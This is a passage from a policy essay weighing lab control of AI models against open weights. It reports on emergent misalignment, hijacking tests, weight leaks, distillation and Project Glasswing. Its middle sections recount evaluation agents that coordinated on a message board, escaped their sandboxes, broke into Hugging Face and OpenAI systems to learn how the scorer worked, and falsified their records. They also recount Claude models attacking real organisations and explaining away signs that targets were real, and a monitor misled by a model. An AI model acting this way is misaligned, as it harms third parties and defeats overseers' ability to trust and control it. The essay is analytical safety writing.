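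In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, but found no good way to make a model learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. The two findings are compatible because stopping early gives up a little performance. It is a separate question whether users would accept this loss, or even know that they had a choice.

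Choosing better data for the original training doesn't seem to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who compared four versions of a model's original training data. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been best aligned beforehand. This fits the pattern Casper and colleagues describe, in which filtering works better for knowledge than for tendencies. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so a developer might be able to warn users which models are at risk.

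These results qualify Stein-Perlman's view that alignment would survive a leak because the new holder has little reason to reverse it. Even a holder who doesn't want to reverse the model's alignment might damage it while teaching the model something else. The risk is probably smaller than the most dramatic experiments suggest, since they train only on bad data and a real company's data would usually be mixed. But nobody is obliged to check a downloaded copy for this damage, whereas a lab that fine-tuned its own model carelessly could find the problem through monitoring and go back to the earlier version.

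The damage may be partly reversible. In the Llama experiment, researchers adjusted the fine-tuned model's internal activity while it ran, pushing it towards honesty. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The researchers could do this because they had the original, well-aligned model and knew the new one had a problem.

### Deception, hijacking and self-copying

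The same Llama experiment also tested deception with MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after the training on financial advice. The drop is smaller than the rise in misaligned answers, and the starting score is perhaps more important. Before that training, this popular open model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but was already often dishonest under pressure. That kind of lying usually serves the role or task that someone has given the model, so it isn't evidence of a hidden plan, but it does mean that a person supervising such a model can't rely on its own account of what it has done.

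A user can also lose control of an agent through hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. So open-weight models are not uniformly worse protected, and copies of the weights keep some protection against hijacking until someone retrains them.

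Persuasion could also matter, since a model that can talk people into helping it needs less technical skill. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) put most of the models it tested in the "yellow zone", its middle category of risk, for persuasion and manipulation, because they could influence people effectively. The tests measured this ability, but not whether the models would try to manipulate anyone for their own purposes.

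The models in the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues were also following instructions, so the tests support worries about reckless users more directly than worries about misalignment.

### From test results to unsupervised copies

None of these experiments measures how often people run a misaligned open model with nobody watching it. A rough estimate would need at least three numbers:

unsupervised misaligned copies = copies in use × share that are misaligned × share of those running unsupervised.

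As an invented example, suppose people use 100,000 fine-tuned copies of a model as agents, 2% of the copies are misaligned, and 5% of the misaligned copies run without supervision. There would then be 100 misaligned copies running unsupervised. If only 0.2% were misaligned, there would be 10. If 2% were misaligned but half of those ran unsupervised, there would be 1,000. Laboratory experiments can help estimate the misalignment rate, but published rates for emergent misalignment range from under 1% to about 40%, and each applies to a particular model and dataset. The experiments don't measure how many copies are in use or what share of the misaligned ones run unsupervised.

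Even an accurate count of the copies would not show what they do. Most emergent-misalignment tests score answers to questions. A model that gives an alarming answer may not act on it over days of work, or may not be capable enough to do much damage if it does. But a user can give a downloaded model tools and permissions that no tester tried.

Better evidence about how people use open models will be hard to get. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to find out how widely these models are used, or for what. Tracing which models descend from others may help researchers count them, but it won't show what an agent is doing on a private computer.

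Open weights make it much easier to study misalignment experimentally. Outside researchers could run the experiments on emergent misalignment because they had the weights to retrain and inspect. Those experiments lack a record of what a capable model does over months of real work, with known permissions and people checking it. Lab-level control can supply that record. If it revealed a problem caused by a common training method, the finding would be relevant to everyone who used the method, including developers of open models, but they would benefit only if the lab told them.

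## Cases in which models or their abilities escaped a lab's control

By late 2026, model weights had leaked, rivals had allegedly copied models through paid services, and AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into another company's servers. Lab-level control is meant to prevent events like the break-in, but it could have done little about the leaks or the copying.

### Leaked weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights stayed in circulation.

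People built on Meta's LLaMA models within days of the leak. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller models on a laptop. On 13 March a team at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions. They had trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. The Stanford team had Meta's permission to use the weights, but hobbyists soon followed the same recipe with leaked copies.

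The LLaMA leak is a poor guide to what would happen if a dangerous model leaked. Nobody suspected the model was misaligned, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. Meta published the next version openly that July. But the leak shows that restrictions on access can fail quickly when a developer gives copies to many outsiders. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers released a compressed copy of an older model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's computers.

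Theft from a lab is harder to document. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025, but a government that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the lab might not notice it.

RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of security for weights by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What such an attack might involve |
|---|---|---|
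| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

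In 2024, RAND considered security level 5 out of reach and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had strengthened the security of its newest model mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly level 3. That statement is now old, and companies publish too little for outsiders to place them on the scale. Braun's argument about stolen weights concerns theft by states, which only levels 4 and 5 should stop.

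Outsiders can also gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had used Claude Mythos Preview, a hacking-capable model it had released to a small number of partners. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the group allegedly got in through one of Anthropic's outside vendors only days after the release, which would again make a trusted third party the weak point. Such access is much less serious than losing the weights, because Anthropic still ran the model and could cut the group off.

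### Copying through the product

A developer can learn from a rival's model without a break-in if the rival sells access to it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had run large campaigns to distil its Claude models. Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its limits on where people may use Claude. That is an average of around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so such accounts could pass for ordinary customers.

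Other American developers made similar complaints. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, three of them disclosed large-scale extraction that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

These are accusations by competitors, and the line between legitimate distillation and an attack is not obvious. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a developer uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law doesn't settle the matter. By then a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject and the White House had issued a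 memo.

It is unclear how much the copying achieved. *2028* describes the result as nearly the capability of a frontier model at a fraction of the cost. It quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, another Chinese developer, who called distillation a shortcut that lets labs avoid building their own systems for producing training data. Distillation therefore mainly saves the copier work on training data. The copier still needs chips, and *2028* concedes that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of computing power. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip export controls. It gives no separate figure for distillation, and it has a commercial interest in both policies.

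Moonshot makes the Kimi models, whose weights anyone can download. If the allegation is true, some of these models' abilities may have come from answers Claude gave to apparently ordinary customers. Securing Claude's weights would not have prevented this, nor would monitoring Claude's behavior more closely, because Claude was doing what its users asked.

But distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use. If a lab keeps a suspect model for its own research, rivals have no outputs to collect and can't start copying it until the lab releases it. Until then, control inside the lab remains useful despite distillation.

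### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software and a specific flaw in it, and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

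Some of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed after finding a way to communicate with one another.

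Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test.

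The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

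Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to escape from OpenAI or gain lasting power, but in some ways their behaviour was worse than ordinary cheating. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few declined, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

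At least 20% of the agents also showed interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsified entries, all obvious tests, in about 7% of the transcripts. The reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automated scorer. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a lab's staff rely on the same records, so a method built to fool a scorer could fool them too.

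Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

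From 13 to 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network. They gained administrator access to a research cluster (linked computers that supported the models' test environments) and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials used by OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events didn't affect customer data.

These events show that guarding against a model and guarding against a thief overlap. RAND's levels describe groups of people with budgets, but here the intruder was already inside and running on the lab's own computing power. Agents with that much access could expose weights just by carelessly leaving credentials where outsiders could find them. At Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Lab-level control is therefore partly a security measure, which Braun overlooks in arguing that weak security is a reason to give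 up on control.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says no important redactions went unexplained. The investigation didn't cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which made errors. Since Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

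### How much better control would have helped

OpenAI had confined the agents to sandboxes, but they escaped through previously unknown software flaws. It had not applied most of its other measures. By then it was monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, a model attacked its surroundings during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software it uses for its models in ChatGPT.

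Both results come from the company whose safeguards failed, and it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened. The results still suggest that fairly ordinary measures would have made a large difference. OpenAI has since required monitoring in all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools.

People also missed chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy activity by agents knocked out the internal service they were misusing. Security staff opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This supports part of Dickson's worry that warning signs inside a lab may not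 lead anyone to act.

Once OpenAI did understand, it deactivated the research model, encrypted the weights and restricted access so tightly that METR's investigators could not run it. OpenAI could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way.

Hugging Face benefited from open weights when it responded to the attack. Its security team asked frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was Chinese and that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The report also says OpenAI took about ten days from the intrusion to tell Hugging Face where the attack had come from.

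### Similar incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A fourth turned up in August. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside contractor's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

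| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it couldn't abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
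| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded the target was real |

These incidents were milder than OpenAI's. The connection was already open, so the models didn't break out of anything. Each worked alone on its assigned task, and none tried to hide its actions. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

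Anthropic changed its view in September after studying the first three incidents more closely. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most of its reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

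Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that the models would behave this way. Most of its safeguards would have caught the behaviour. The filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and its new live monitors reliably detect such behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor can thus repeat the mistakes of the model it reviews, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's confidence that its own monitor would have worked.

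The same model, Mythos 5, also took unauthorised actions outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that AISI reported on 4 August that the model had done so on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Meta has also reported a model hacking real systems during testing, according to Axios. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, though most of these were probably less serious.

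Known cases of misaligned behaviour come mainly from labs partly because labs are where people look for it. Labs and their testers run models for long periods on hacking tasks with the filters off, and they keep the transcripts. Anthropic searched 481 million of its own transcripts for further incidents, but nobody does a search like that on private copies of open-weight models. Victims can also miss such an attack. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed anything. A downloaded model could have done something similar without anyone recording it as an AI incident.

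The break-in was the kind of warning that critics of control say good control would suppress. It prompted Anthropic's search and led both companies to tighten their safeguards. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If OpenAI's monitors had caught the agents a day earlier, outsiders might never have heard of it. But Anthropic disclosed incidents that the victims hadn't detected, so a lab can pass on a warning without waiting for a disaster.

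### When the public has comparable models

The public had no access to the model behind most of the attack when it happened, which supports concentrating control on the leading labs, at least for a while. It is less clear how long their lead will last. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has arguably already caught up with Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. It did about as well in AISI's hacking tests, though it may not be as reckless.

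GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and METR thinks the model's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A downloaded model comes without such filters.

However, a small group could not easily reproduce the attack. OpenAI says the agents behind it mostly used an exceptionally large amount of computation, and METR thinks that together they did things no single agent of similar ability could have done. Someone with a few chips could run only a handful of agents rather than 700.

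In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with better models might be able to take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If open-weight models then trail by four to seven months, as they roughly do on long hacking tasks, people could download an equally capable model some time between July 2027 and April 2028. This is one person's forecast, and the lag may change. But on those figures, control inside the labs would be the main protection for only a few months after the danger appeared, plus however long the labs kept their models unreleased.

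## What a head start bought: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A few months' warning helps only people who can act on it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Open-weight models about as capable arrived five to seven months later. By then at least one of those organisations had fixed hundreds of flaws, but the maintainers of other software had thousands left to fix.

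### Spending the delay on defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) had already argued for using the lag in this way. She was answering a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks such measures can delay access to dangerous models but can't prevent it indefinitely, because any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to match. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

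A government trying to keep everyone below a fixed level would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

She proposes instead to accept that the ability will spread and prepare for it. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to warn the operators of power grids, plan how to recover from large attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Much of this needs no AI. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner admits it may still be too short,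 especially if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work out what to prepare. It describes harm as a chain: someone develops an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, that use causes initial harm, and further damage follows. Keeping weights closed or training a model to refuse requests affects the first two steps. Adaptation assumes the ability will spread and addresses the other three.

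Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, which they call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise the emails, which is defence. It can keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less, which is a remedy.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

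Anthropic called its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview Project Glasswing. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model did significantly better than earlier ones at simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

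About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic then extended access to 150 more organisations.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at about 420. Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change both to more capable models and to Mozilla getting much better at directing them and filtering out false alarms. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox flaws in February, which Anthropic says was more than people had reported in any single month of 2025.

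Firefox is also one of the easier programs to fix, because Mozilla has its own security staff and can send an update to hundreds of millions of users. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and many of them lack these resources.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the security flaws it has found using its models. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared it with other records since the spring. The table shows his November figures, taken from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

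| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 7,349 |
| Listed, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had marked about 0.6% of its findings as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, it added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Fixes had averaged about 31 a month since April. At that rate, maintainers would need 13 years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

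These numbers make the project look worse than it was, though Garrity thinks they are damning. Nobody had checked most of the 37,966 findings, so some won't be real flaws. The ledger also leaves out many repairs. In April, Mozilla fixed nearly 400 more bugs than in a typical month, an increase larger than the ledger's total fixes for all software. Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger.

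He also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, and he doubts that the rest were much use to them. But attackers may also have left the rest unused because maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed about 6,000, and it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to see everything, and it launched a tool that let maintainers scan their own code and sort the results.

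This passes the checking on to the volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine were undecided. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are true positives. One program is a small sample, but a maintainer with results like Stenberg's spends a lot of time on a few small repairs.

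Neither count measures how many fixes reached users, and a fix protects only people who have installed it. Mozilla can largely handle installation for Firefox users. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, thinks AI tools will favour defenders in new software, since developers can find the flaws before anyone uses it. He is less hopeful about older software and connected devices, many of which have no security team and some of which cannot be updated. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a similar warning about security cameras, door controls and heating systems in large buildings. A longer head start would help the owners of such devices only if they used it to replace or disconnect them.

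### How long the lead lasted

Claims that an open-weight model had caught up began in the summer, when SecureWorld reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Government tests don't support that claim for hacking as a whole, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, the February model. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at building exploits, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in another CAISI test.

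Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had let the model practise in controlled environments to train it specifically to find flaws. On the company's own figures, which Axios reported, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench.

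By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) is a little more cautious in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Barry's lag of six to seven months also suggests that GLM-5.3 wasn't quite as good as Mythos Preview, because counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release gives the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed.

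Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, removed most of the doubt about whether an open model could match Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that it did about as well as the newer Mythos 5 in the hacking tests described earlier. The head start therefore lasted nearly five months if it ended when anyone could download a model with the same kind of ability, and about seven if it ended when an open model clearly performed as well.

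Open models took seven months to match Mythos Preview, which is less than one might have expected. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models usually lag the trend by four to seven months, they should have needed about a year, so they must have made an unusual jump of their own. A lab planning to use a head start shouldn't assume that a large improvement over its own past models will give it an equally large lead over everyone else.

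Glasswing's partners also weren't the only people with a model of this kind. AISI measured a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April, and an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview within days of its release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the US government banned access to Mythos worldwide in June, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. If the ban covered Glasswing's partners, they lost some of their time to prepare.

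### Attacks on six Firefox releases

Even when developers used the head start well, their software was still vulnerable once the ability had spread. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. This delay, which security researchers call the patch gap, used to matter less because few people had the skill and time to exploit it.

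*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each came out. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user merely opened a web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and no provider's safeguards stopped the researchers. They allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12.

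The low price per attack excludes preparation. The researchers, who work at Epoch AI, spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it, though they don't think this shows a better model would fail. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

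Each attack in the study began with a flaw that Mozilla had already repaired in its code, but users were still exposed until the update arrived. On the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second flaw, which nobody had yet published or repaired. Each published repair gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. If maintainers work through a large backlog after attackers have capable models, they publish thousands of these clues, and people who are slow to update are in more danger than before. The early months of a head start are therefore worth more than the later ones, because fewer attackers can use the clues.

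Defenders had some notice. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on 8 June that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks, and that Anthropic had tested it on Firefox. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. By the end of October, both Firefox and Chrome had moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days.

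Many organisations patch much more slowly than browser makers. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure and aimed it at government customers. He says most organisations couldn't even meet to approve the patch in that time.

### What restricted access costs

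*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article published in the legal and security journal Lawfare two months after the launch, describes the drawbacks of restricting a model. Restriction delays useful products. It also makes the developer's claims about the model hard for outsiders to check, as Garrity's months of piecing together records illustrate. And it gives only some organisations access. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies, while hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems with few security staff, had to wait.

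Ee and Kraprayoon still favour restricted access as a way to buy time, but they think the time will be wasted without a plan for using it. Someone has to decide which defenders need help first, turn a general model into a tool that works in a hospital, and send people to install it. They point to an American government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, and to China's experience with Covid-19. China kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained poorly vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

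Most of the ledger's figures came out after their article and largely support it. Glasswing gave defenders a very good way to find flaws but much less help checking and repairing them.

Other developers have made different choices. OpenAI gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to a hacking model and argues for wider distribution. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after giving selected security partners early access. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

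Both arguments have some force, and the newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the model "lent both sides credibility". But curl's maintainer lacked time, not access to reports from a powerful model, and publishing the weights doesn't give volunteers more time.

### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

This disagreement intensified in July 2026. After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, more than a hundred companies signed the letter in support of open weights. They argued that such models expand access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. On safety, they argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI's capabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

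Some evidence from hacking supports the letter. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its servers after the filters on closed models blocked the work. The Firefox researchers told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. Far more people also defend software than any one company could vet.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published that month. He said the company had never wanted a ban, and that one aimed at American businesses would do little about misuse because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected both safety claims as general rules. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years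 even in the best case.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same contrast. They call Mythos easy to deal with in some ways, because companies such as Mozilla controlled the software and could repair it themselves, perhaps with only a few weeks' lead. Vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles take much longer. A head start of five to seven months is enough for a browser maker to change how it releases updates, but it is only a small part of the time needed for a defence that takes several years. Governments would have to start on biological defences before any model had the dangerous ability, when there would be weaker evidence that the defences were needed.

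Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. He wrote that the tests, rather than either side's assumptions, should settle whether open models are riskier. To be effective, the testing would have to be global, so China would have to take part.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories benefit from cheap open ones. OpenAI signed the letter while requiring organisations to register before they could use its best hacking models. Amodei gave no measurements showing that attackers have the advantage in biology, but he didn't need them to dispute the claim that wide access *necessarily* favours defenders.

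For hacking, the answer probably changes over time. The experts Axios interviewed expect AI eventually to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, and to write code without flaws. They also expect two or three years in which attackers benefit from automation and defenders haven't caught up. The ledger and the Firefox study both fit that expectation. A head start of several months covers only part of that period, so defenders would need a new one with each generation of models.

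### Preparing for a misaligned model

Toner says her argument doesn't apply to loss of control. She writes that people have a lot of experience with new tools falling into the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than humans.

Some of the same preparations would also help against rogue models. A repaired browser is as hard for a rogue model to break into as it is for a criminal. Better-maintained machines would also have been harder for the self-copying models described earlier to reach. A company that checks every order for synthetic DNA doesn't need to know whether a person or a model placed it. Bernardi and colleagues' remedies for terrorist attacks on computer systems include backup power in hospitals and practised plans for restarting an electricity grid, which would limit the damage whoever caused it.

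Bernardi and colleagues also discuss loss of control directly, but as a slower process. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because these seem to work well, until nobody can properly check what they decide. They suggest defences such as requiring human approval for the most serious decisions, protecting whistleblowers and keeping AI out of some roles until it has proved trustworthy. These are rules for institutions that can be expected to obey them. Someone running a downloaded model might ignore them, and might not know that anything was wrong with the model.

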